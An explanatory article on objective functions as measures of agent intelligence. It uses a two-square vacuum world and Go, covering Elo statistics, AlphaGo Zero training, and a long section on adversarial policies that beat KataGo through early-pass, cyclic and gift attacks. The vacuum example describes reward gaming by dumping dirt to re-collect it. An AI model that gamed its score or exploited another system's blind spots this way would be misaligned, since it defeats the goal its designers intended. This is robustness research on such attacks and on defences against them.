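# Objective Functions as a Measure of an Agent's Intelligence: Simple and Complex Objectives, with Go as the Example

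## What is an objective function, and why is it used to judge an agent?

An objective function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome, or to a whole course of events, with higher numbers for better results. People who work in artificial intelligence (AI) use such rules to state what a machine should achieve and to check how well it did. By a common account in the field, an agent is more intelligent the more consistently its actions lead to outcomes that its objective function scores highly. The board game Go is a convenient test of this account because its objective can be stated in one line, but playing well is very hard.

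### A vacuum cleaner with two squares to clean

Most of the vocabulary comes from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including the rules that determine what each action leads to. People, robots and programs are all agents. A clock is a degenerate case because it perceives nothing. Calling something an agent is a way of analysing it and doesn't imply that it has a mind.

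The running example in a later edition of *Intelligent Agents* is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. At each step the machine observes which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far. A very short policy is enough here: suck up dirt if the square is dirty, otherwise move to the other square.

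Whether that is a good policy depends on the objective function. If the function measures the amount of dirt collected in an eight-hour shift, a machine can raise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. (In the 1995 edition, the machine brings in a fresh load of dirt every morning.) The later edition instead recommends one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise.

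To see how much the choice matters, suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, both squares start dirty, and the machine starts on A. The judge counts clean squares at the end of every step, and the machine can dump what it has collected.

| Policy | Dirt collected | Clean squares, summed over all steps | Clean squares, minus one point per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean both squares, then keep moving between them | 2 | 1,998 | 1,000 |
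| Clean both squares, then stop | 2 | 1,998 | 1,997 |
| Clean A, dump the dirt on A, clean A again, and so on | 500 | 500 | 500 |

By the account of intelligence, the dumping machine is the most intelligent if we use the "dirt collected" column, but it comes last if we count clean squares. The two tidy machines tie unless the score penalizes movement, in which case the one that stops does far better. Russell and Norvig advise scoring what one wants to see in the environment, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. This still leaves some choices open. A machine that does a mediocre job all day can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that works furiously and takes long breaks, and someone has to decide whether that difference matters.

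### From performance to intelligence

Russell and Norvig call the judge's objective function the "performance measure" and insist that outside observers set it. Asking the agent how it did would not work, because some agents could not answer and others would fool themselves, like people who decide they never wanted what they failed to get. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) raise a similar worry that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could award itself the maximum forever.

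The agent does not need to know the performance measure. A calculator's square-root function does extremely well when judged on whether it shows correct square roots, but nothing inside the calculator has to represent that standard.

Russell and Norvig use this measure to define *rationality*. A rational agent chooses the action it can expect to score best, given what it has perceived and what it knew beforehand. Because the choice depends on expectation, a rational action can still turn out badly. In their example, a pedestrian makes a sensible decision to cross an empty street in Paris to greet a friend, but is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner.

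Objectives can also be used to define intelligence. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Russell traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that people take the end as given and deliberate about the means, and then to Antoine Arnauld, who in the seventeenth century proposed maximising the expected value of the outcome. When AI began in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers needed a definition of intelligence, and by Russell's account this one prevailed over the alternative of imitating human thought.

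A perfect score on an objective function can reflect the foresight of an agent's designer rather than the agent's own intelligence. Russell and Norvig give the example of a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. The clock then shows the wrong time, but it is still acting rationally because it has no way to perceive the trip. If the manufacturer had foreseen the trip and built in the right adjustment, the clock would show the right time, but Russell and Norvig concede that the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer.

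Computing time is another problem. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing an action takes computing time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. They prefer to ask whether an agent does as well as possible with the computing resources it has. On that view, a score that is good for a small machine can be poor for a large one.

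*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) ties intelligence to an objective by starting from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Many of these speak of succeeding, adapting or profiting from experience, which implies that there is something to succeed at. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without an objective might still be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence "would have no observable consequences". This seems right, but it concerns what an observer can measure and leaves the nature of intelligence open. It also establishes only that a judge needs *some* objective, not which one or whether one is enough. Legg and Hutter's own formal measure is based on success across a wide range of environments.

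Legg and Hutter also emphasize the expected result of a choice over its actual result, and they illustrate this with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player wins the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be answering "Yes", but this time that answer gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the more intelligent choice.

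### Utility, reward, loss and fitness

Objective functions go by different names in different fields, and the differences are not purely verbal.

Economists and decision theorists use *utility* to mean a number for how desirable a state is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions (such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C), one can treat that person as maximising the expected value of some utility function, even if nobody has written that function down.

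In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, a *reward* is the number an agent receives at one step. The *value* of a situation is the total reward expected from that point onward under a given policy. Judging an agent by its rewards requires deciding how many steps to count, as an example from Legg and Hutter shows. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. Another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads 936 to 900.

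Statisticians minimise an expected *loss* and control engineers minimise a *cost*. Changing the sign turns either into an objective function in the sense used here, where higher is better. In evolutionary computing, *fitness* influences how many descendants each candidate program leaves. It acts on a population over generations, and no individual program has to receive it as a signal.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and found flaws in nearly all the published self-driving reward functions they examined. They argue that their insights also apply to objectives expressed as cost functions or performance metrics.

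### What the designer wants, what the judge scores, what the agent learns from

A more damaging confusion is to use "the objective" for three different things. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *performance measure* is the objective function an outside judge uses to score the agent. The *training signal* is the numbers the agent learns from. The vacuum cleaner's owner wants a clean home, a reviewer might count clean squares over time, and an engineer might train the machine with a point for every bit of dirt it picks up, because weighing dirt is easier than measuring how clean a floor is.

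*RDA* (2026), a paper on designing rewards automatically, has a separate symbol for each. An instruction *I* describes the intended behaviour. A learning procedure *L* takes an environment *E* and a reward function *R* and produces a policy. A score function *S* then compares the policy's behaviour with the instruction. The designer's problem is to find the reward function that makes

*S*( *L*(*E*, *R*), *I* )

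as large as possible. *R* enters this formula only through the policy that it produces, so the best training signal need not look anything like the performance measure.

AlphaZero, for example, is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) judged it at Go by a 100-game match against an earlier program, which AlphaZero won 60 to 40. But its neural network learned by reducing a loss, which included the error in its predictions of who would win.

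In that case the training signal served the goal well, but this doesn't always happen, and the intended goal is often hard to put into numbers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that the designer's true reward function is too complex to write out exactly, so the agent optimises a stand-in. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest treating a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the scenarios the designer had in mind for training. A reward that works on the terrain the designer pictured may cause a robot to behave very badly on terrain that nobody considered.

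### The rules of Go

Go avoids much of this trouble because its rules define winning. The rules described here follow the American Go Association's *Concise Rules of Go* (1991).

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 intersections. Black moves first. On each turn, a player either places a stone on an empty intersection or passes. A stone stays where it was placed unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player who fills the last empty intersection next to an enemy group captures the group and takes it off the board. No move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board with the same player to move. Two passes in a row normally end the game, and the players then remove any stones they agree could not have escaped capture.

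A player's *territory* is the empty points that only that player's living stones surround. Under *area scoring*, each player counts territory plus living stones on the board. The other common method counts territory and subtracts the stones the opponent has captured. Under the AGA rules, both methods give the same score margin, the difference in points between the two players.

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives 7.5 points of compensation, called *komi*. Under the rules that KataGo (2021), a Go program, implements, the higher score wins and equal scores are a draw. Area counts are always whole numbers, so the half point prevents draws. For example, if Black finishes with 184 points of area and White with 177, a komi of 7 would tie the game at 184, but with 7.5 White wins by half a point. The ban on repeating positions prevents endless cycles of captures, the other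 way a game could have no winner.

These few rules allow about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, according to Russell, yet the objective is very simple: 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The score margin doesn't count, so a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by 50.5.

The automated taxi in the later edition of *Intelligent Agents* has a complex objective. It should be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable, but some of these aims conflict, so someone has to set the trade-offs. Objectives can also be complex because they depend on the history of the agent's actions, or because a program has learned them from human judgements.

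## How can one tell that one agent pursues an objective better than another?

The winner of a single game of Go isn't necessarily the better player, just as the lucky survivor in the game of twenty $10 notes wasn't the more intelligent one. The sensible answer in that game depended on what the player could know. Twelve rounds of experience fit the rules "Yes always pays" and "Yes pays twelve times and then kills" equally well. To choose between such rules, Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. For example, 2, 4, 6, 8 fits a polynomial whose next value is 58, but the test-taker who writes 10 gets the mark. A good test should therefore reward the sensible answer on average, even if that answer sometimes fails. Nobody can observe an average over everything that might have happened, so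 a judge has to estimate it by repeating the game.

Repeating a contest a few times gives little evidence of which agent is better. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, lost the first game of a three-game match against KataGo and won the other two. Shin played with a two-stone handicap, meaning Black had two stones on the board before White's first move. If Shin had the same chance of winning each game, two wins out of three are consistent with any chance between 9% and 99%, at the 95% confidence level. A player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would still win a three-game match about 22% of the time.

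### Elo ratings and sample size

Go and chess players usually express strength as an Elo rating. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, a paper about a program for the small 9-by-9 board, give the formula for the difference between two players' ratings:

*E*<sub>1</sub> − *E*<sub>2</sub> = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>( *P*(player 1 wins) / *P*(player 2 wins) )

Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. Two players with equal ratings should each win 50% of their games against each other, and a player rated 400 points higher should win ten games for every loss.

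Suppose a program wins 220 of 400 games against a rival. Its win rate is 55%, so the ratio in the formula is 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 and the Elo difference is about 35 points. The standard error of the win rate is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 60%. The corresponding Elo difference ranges from about 1 to 70 points. After 400 games, the judge has barely enough evidence to say which program is stronger, and cannot say by how much. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many games, which is why Morandin and colleagues went from 100 games per setting to 400 when their results proved too variable.

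KataGo's match against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, gave a clearer result with the same number of games. Wu (2020) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo won 239 of the 400, a lead of 69 Elo points, plus or minus 36 (two standard deviations). Even the low end of that range, 33 points, corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, so KataGo was almost certainly the stronger program under those conditions.

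This arithmetic assumes that the games are independent and the conditions fair. Two programs that always choose the same move in the same position would play one game 400 times, so Wu added some randomness to the first 20 turns in the roughly 21,000 games behind KataGo's published ratings. Colour also affects the results. When strong versions of SAI played against themselves on the small board with a komi of 7.5, they won 75% of their games as White and 23% as Black. If one copy had always taken White, the formula would have rated it about 190 points above an identical copy. Morandin and colleagues gave each side White half the time.

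### Rock, paper, scissors

An Elo rating is a single number, so it cannot describe players who beat one another in a cycle. Suppose program A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Each result alone implies a lead of 147 points, but A cannot be rated above B, B above C, and C above A. The best fit gives all three programs the same rating, which predicts a 50–50 split in every pairing instead of the actual 70–30.

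Morandin and colleagues found cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, among the hundreds of neural networks that SAI's training produced. The cycles were more frequent among mature networks, where an unusual opening could make up for weaker play afterward. Testing each network only against its predecessor is also thought to inflate ratings. The team therefore set up some 13,000 pairings among about 1,000 networks.

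This matters for the word "consistently" in the account of intelligence, since an agent's average result depends on whom it plays. If opponent *o* turns up in a share *w*(*o*) of the games, the average is

Σ *w*(*o*) × *P*(the agent beats *o*)

and someone has to choose the shares. A Go program that learns by playing itself has, in effect, put nearly all the weight on opponents like itself. There were reasons to hope that this was harmless. In an idealised form, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that cycles become rarer in games like Go as skill increases.

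### Beating KataGo without playing well

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested that hope in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. An adversary started from random play and learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with the weaker ones. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass. Its only special advantage was access to KataGo's neural network, which it could run on any position to predict KataGo's replies.

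The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. The researchers had KataGo play under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version for computers in which players do not remove dead stones by agreement at the end. Every stone on the board counts as alive, and an empty region belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's area. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed in turn, and KataGo lost the points for its territory because of the stray stones.

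This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means it chose moves directly from its network's output without examining continuations. KataGo is comparable to a top-100 European player even without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

This is more than a dispute about scoring, because KataGo's training had also used Tromp-Taylor rules, and it lost by that objective. Human players would have removed the stray stones and given KataGo the game.

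The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. Wang and colleagues describe this version as about as strong as the original. In 1,000 games without search, it won 456 against the original. The 95% interval for that win rate runs from 42.5% to 48.7%, which excludes 50%, so the patch did weaken KataGo slightly, by about 30 Elo points according to the arithmetic above.

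A second adversary, trained against the patched version, found a deeper flaw. In its *cyclic attack*, the adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. The ring can run short of empty neighbouring points like any other group, but KataGo's network badly misjudges such rings. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo passes up many chances to save the stones.

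Programmers measure a program's search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the cyclic adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. Increasing the search to ten million visits helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. That much search is also prohibitively slow, taking more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

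Neither adversary is good at Go, and almost anyone who plays seriously, including amateurs, beats them. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues were looking for such a cycle, because an opponent that beat everyone would just be a stronger player.

Elo ratings misrepresent the cyclic adversary's strength. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Tony Wang, a self-described weak amateur, beats the adversary, yet he remarked in an online comment that a 3.5% win rate against the human world number one would imply a rating of about 3245, high enough for the world's top 250.

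People can learn the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, records that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. Pelrine also trapped the program's ring of stones in the lost game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Fifteen games is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for Pelrine's win rate starts at 68%.

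### How far the repairs held

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used just 32 visits. But once Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. The first was KataGo's own adversarial training. They tested networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network. For the second, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against the latest KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network, which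 processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table compares the main results with those of Wang and colleagues. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Early pass | none | 99.9% |
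| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last of the nine adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
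| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the *gift attack*, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to recapture one. The ban on repeating a position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The blunder is hard to explain because KataGo's network receives the illegal moves as part of its input.

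The defences helped. With 4,096 visits, the program produced by the nine rounds withstood a fresh adversary, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any *fixed* attack takes little computing. But every defence failed when somebody trained a new attacker, often with a small fraction of the computing used for the defender. The separately trained adversary in the table took less than 5%. Most of the new attacks were variants of the old one. The rings look much alike to a human player, and a novice can easily be taught to deal with them, but what the networks learned from one variant didn't transfer to the next.

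The vision transformer's failure counts against the theory that convolutional networks cause the blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

Researchers have since looked for ways to find such flaws with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches, without training an attacker, for situations in which a game-playing agent makes mistakes.

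### The average opponent and the worst one

Against any realistic mixture of opponents, KataGo pursues the objective of winning far better than a human amateur does, even though it loses most of its games to the cyclic attack. A rough calculation with two kinds of opponent, professionals and the cyclic adversary, supports this. Suppose KataGo always beats the professionals and wins 2.7% of its games against the adversary, while the amateur always loses to the professionals and always beats the adversary. The amateur then has a higher average win rate only if the adversary makes up more than 51% of the opponents.

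But KataGo isn't better against *every* opponent, so its ranking depends on how much weight each opponent gets. Those weights can also change. Before 2022 almost nobody played for a cyclic capture. After the attack became public, other people used it against several leading programs, including Tencent's FineArt. An average over last year's opponents is a poor guide to how a program will do against opponents who know its weakness.

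An alternative is to judge an agent by how it does against the opponent that is hardest for it. Game theorists call the related measure *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against the agent than it could against perfect play. Nobody can compute this for a game as large as Go, and an adversary's win rate only sets a lower limit on it. Judging by the worst case is also too harsh to be useful here, because every real player has some weakness. A perfectly chosen opponent might beat both KataGo and a beginner every time, and they would get the same score.

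Tseng and colleagues use narrower standards: whether anyone can make the agent commit a losing blunder that a human would not, how much computing it takes to train an opponent that beats the agent, and how efficiently the agent can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. KataGo failed the first and did badly on the second, although its average play is far above any human's. A claim that an agent achieves its objective consistently should include both its average result against a stated field of opponents and its result against an opponent who has looked for its weaknesses.

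### Comparing scores on different objectives

So far, we have compared agents with the same objective. When the objectives differ, the raw scores have no common unit. A Go program's average result lies between 0 and 1, while the tidy vacuum cleaner in the two-square world scored 1,998, but this difference doesn't show that the vacuum cleaner is more intelligent. Multiplying all its points by ten would raise its score tenfold without changing which policy is best.

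A common remedy is to place the score *S* on a scale that runs from an agent choosing at random to the best possible agent:

(*S* − *S*<sub>random</sub>) / (*S*<sub>optimal</sub> − *S*<sub>random</sub>)

A normalised score gives random behaviour 0 and optimal behaviour 1. Multiplying every raw score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the normalised score.

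Correcting for what a random machine would score can make a large difference. In the two-square world, suppose a machine earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps. A machine that chooses at random between moving left, moving right, sucking and doing nothing soon cleans both squares by chance and averages about 1,982 points, compared with 1,998 for the best policy. A machine that scores 1,990 is therefore only halfway between random and optimal, even though it has 99.6% of the maximum score.

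Legg and Hutter normalise differently, by allowing only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. This caps the reward at the same value everywhere but doesn't fix the score of a random agent, which might still collect 0.9 in an easy environment. They also describe a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The random and optimal scores are then equal, so the fraction above becomes 0/0. An undefined result seems right here, because good and bad agents earn the same reward.

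Normalising scores doesn't make objectives equally hard. An agent needs very little skill to reach half the optimal score in a world of two squares, but a great deal to do so in Go, so equal fractions of the optimal score on different objectives are not evidence of equal intelligence. The optimal score is also often unknown. Nobody has worked out perfect play on the full Go board, so a judge usually has to use the best known agent's score instead.

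### Equal computing time

Longer search usually makes a program stronger, so a match is a poor test of which program is better unless the judge controls how much computing each one uses. Wu did this in two ways when comparing KataGo with ELF OpenGo. In the match with 239 wins, both programs made 1,600 playouts per move (a playout is much the same as a visit). In two further matches, both had the same time per move on a single graphics processor, and KataGo won 246 out of 400 games at 9 seconds and 254 at 7.5 seconds. The three estimates of KataGo's lead, 69, 81 and 96 Elo points, each have a margin of error of about 36, so they don't show that the choice between equal playouts and equal time made any difference.

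It can matter a lot elsewhere. A larger network takes longer over each position, so comparing agents at equal numbers of playouts favors the larger one. Wu warns of this with Leela Zero, whose final network had twice as many layers of processing blocks as ELF's. Computing during training also matters when judging how well an agent learns. Wang and colleagues kept track of both, since otherwise anyone could "attack" KataGo by training a copy of it for longer.

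There is no obvious way to equalize computing between a person and a machine. Shin's match against KataGo was deliberately unequal, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30-second periods. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Shin also received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, and in the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early to protect that lead. A handicap can make a match more informative, because losing every even game shows only that the gap is large. But Shin's two wins are evidence about how KataGo plays under these conditions. Without a handicap, Lee Sedol lost 1–4 to an AI program in 2016, and Ke Jie lost 0–3 in 2017.

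## How does a Go program learn from nothing but wins and losses?

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. The version that played Lee had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started from random moves and learned only from the rules and the results of its own games. It became stronger than every earlier version, and KataGo and most other top programs have since learned in much the same way.

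### One and zero, or plus and minus one

The usual objective for Go gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but the AlphaGo papers use +1 and −1. For judging a policy this makes no difference. If an agent wins with probability *p*, its average score is *p* under the first rule and

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

under the second. A policy that wins 60% of its games scores 0.6 or 0.2, and one that wins 55% scores 0.55 or 0.1. Whichever policy has the higher *p* also has the higher 2*p* − 1, so the two rules always rank policies in the same order. Any other pair of numbers would do too, as long as a win gets the larger one. A judge could award 1,000 points for a win and 999 for a loss.

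The scale of the rewards matters inside a training algorithm. AlphaGo Zero learns partly by reducing the square of its prediction errors. An error on the scale from −1 to +1 is twice as large as the same error on the scale from 0 to 1, so its square is four times as large. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave predicting results and predicting moves equal weight in training, which they justified by noting that the rewards were +1 and −1. With rewards of 1 and 0, the same formula would have given the results a quarter of the influence.

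### Which move deserves the credit?

In Go the reward is zero after every move except the last. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues), the paper on the original AlphaGo, puts the length of a game at about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each. Many games go past 200. When Black loses, the result doesn't show which of Black's hundred or so moves was the mistake. AI researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. Allen Newell, a founder of the field, doubted that a win or loss alone carried enough information for a machine to learn a complex game in any reasonable time. He proposed rewarding subgoals along the way.

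AlphaGo's most famous move shows how long it can take for a move's value to become clear. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone turned out to be in just the right place about a hundred moves later.

In principle, a program could find the better of two moves in a position by trying each many times. Suppose one move wins 50% of the time and the other 45%. If the program tries each in about 800 games, the difference will be about two standard errors, enough to stand out from the noise. But after the first few dozen moves, almost no position ever occurs twice, let alone 1,600 times. The program therefore has to apply what it learns from one position to similar ones, and it uses a neural network to do this.

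The original AlphaGo assigned credit crudely at first. After one of its networks played a game against an earlier version of itself, training made every move by the winner a little more likely and every move by the loser a little less likely. This rewards blunders made in won games, but blunders occur more often in lost games, so they become rarer over many games. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from, which had been trained to imitate human players.

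A second network, which had to predict the winner from a position, at first memorised the complete human games it was trained on. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could do well by recognising the game instead of evaluating the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and trained the network on those. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

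### How AlphaGo Zero plays and trains

AlphaGo Zero has a single network. Its input is the stones on the board now and in the seven previous positions, plus the colour to move. It has two outputs:

- **p**, a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 intersections and a pass)
- *v*, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move.

A *v* of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning, since 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The network's weights (its adjustable numbers) are random at the start of training, so both outputs are useless.

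Training then repeats four steps.

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, searching ahead before each move.
2. When a game ends, the program scores the final board by the Tromp-Taylor rules. It stores every position of the game together with the search's recommendation, **π**, and the result, *z*. *z* is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise.
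3. The program draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games, and adjusts the network so that **p** moves closer to **π**, and *v* closer to *z*.
4. After every 1,000 such adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. A network that was merely as good would pass about 2% of the time.

The steps run in parallel on different machines. The program resigns hopeless games to save time, but it plays a tenth of its games to the end to check that it isn't resigning games it could have won.

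The search in step 1 is called *Monte Carlo tree search*. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. For every move it has considered, the program records the number of visits *N*, the average value *Q* of the positions that the search reached through that move, and the probability *P* that the network gave the move in the first place. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*, where

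*U* = *c*<sub>puct</sub> × *P* × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + *N*)

and *c*<sub>puct</sub> is a constant that controls how much the search explores. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it, and the program updates *N* and *Q* for every move on the way there. (A position that is good for White counts as bad for Black, so the sign flips at each turn.)

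For example, suppose that Black has only three sensible moves. After 100 simulations, with *c*<sub>puct</sub> set to 1, the record might look like this:

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.20 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The network ranked A first, so A got most of the early visits. But the positions that follow B have turned out better, so the next simulation goes to B. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds. If these averages held, B would end with roughly 1,440 visits, A with 128 and C with 32. Dividing these counts by 1,600 gives the search's move probabilities, **π** = (0.08, 0.90, 0.02).

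Search improves on the network's choice because the network rates A, B and C without looking ahead, while the search examines hundreds of later positions. Near the end of a game, some of its simulations reach finished boards, where the rules give the exact result and no estimate is needed.

During the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random, with probability proportional to the number of times the search visited it, so that it trains on a variety of positions. After that it plays the most visited move. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities at the start of every search, because the search might otherwise never try a good move to which the network gives a low probability.

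### One position through one update

Step 3 works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Suppose the network gave Black's position a value of *v* = 0.2 and the three moves probabilities of **p** = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Black played B, which ranked first in the search, and lost the game about 120 moves later, so *z* = −1.

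*(z − v)²* is the squared error of the predicted result, which here is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. If Black had won, it would have been 0.64.

*−π · log p* is the *cross-entropy*, which is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search recommends. With natural logarithms it comes to

−(0.08 × log 0.50 + 0.90 × log 0.30 + 0.02 × log 0.20) = 1.17

It would fall to its minimum, 0.38, if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly.

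The term *c‖θ‖²* is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights (θ), multiplied by a constant *c*, which was 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

Training calculates which way each output should move to reduce the loss, then takes a small step that way. The table shows the result of applying a step of size 0.1 directly to the numbers that the network's last layer turns into **p** and *v*, ignoring the small effect of the third term.

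| Output | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Probability of C | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| *v* | 0.20 | −1 | −0.03 |

The first two terms of the loss fall from 2.61 to 2.06. In the real program the change is much smaller, because this position is one of 2,048 in its batch and the step size starts at 0.01. All positions share the weights that the program changes, so its estimates for similar positions shift too.

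Black lost this game after playing B, but the update makes B *more* likely because the target for the moves comes from the search. The result affects only *v*. If B is a bad move, the positions that follow it will keep leading to losses and their values will fall. Later searches will then find a lower *Q* for B and visit it less, and the network will learn to avoid it. If Black lost because of a blunder 80 moves later, other games that pass through similar positions will end in wins and pull *v* back up.

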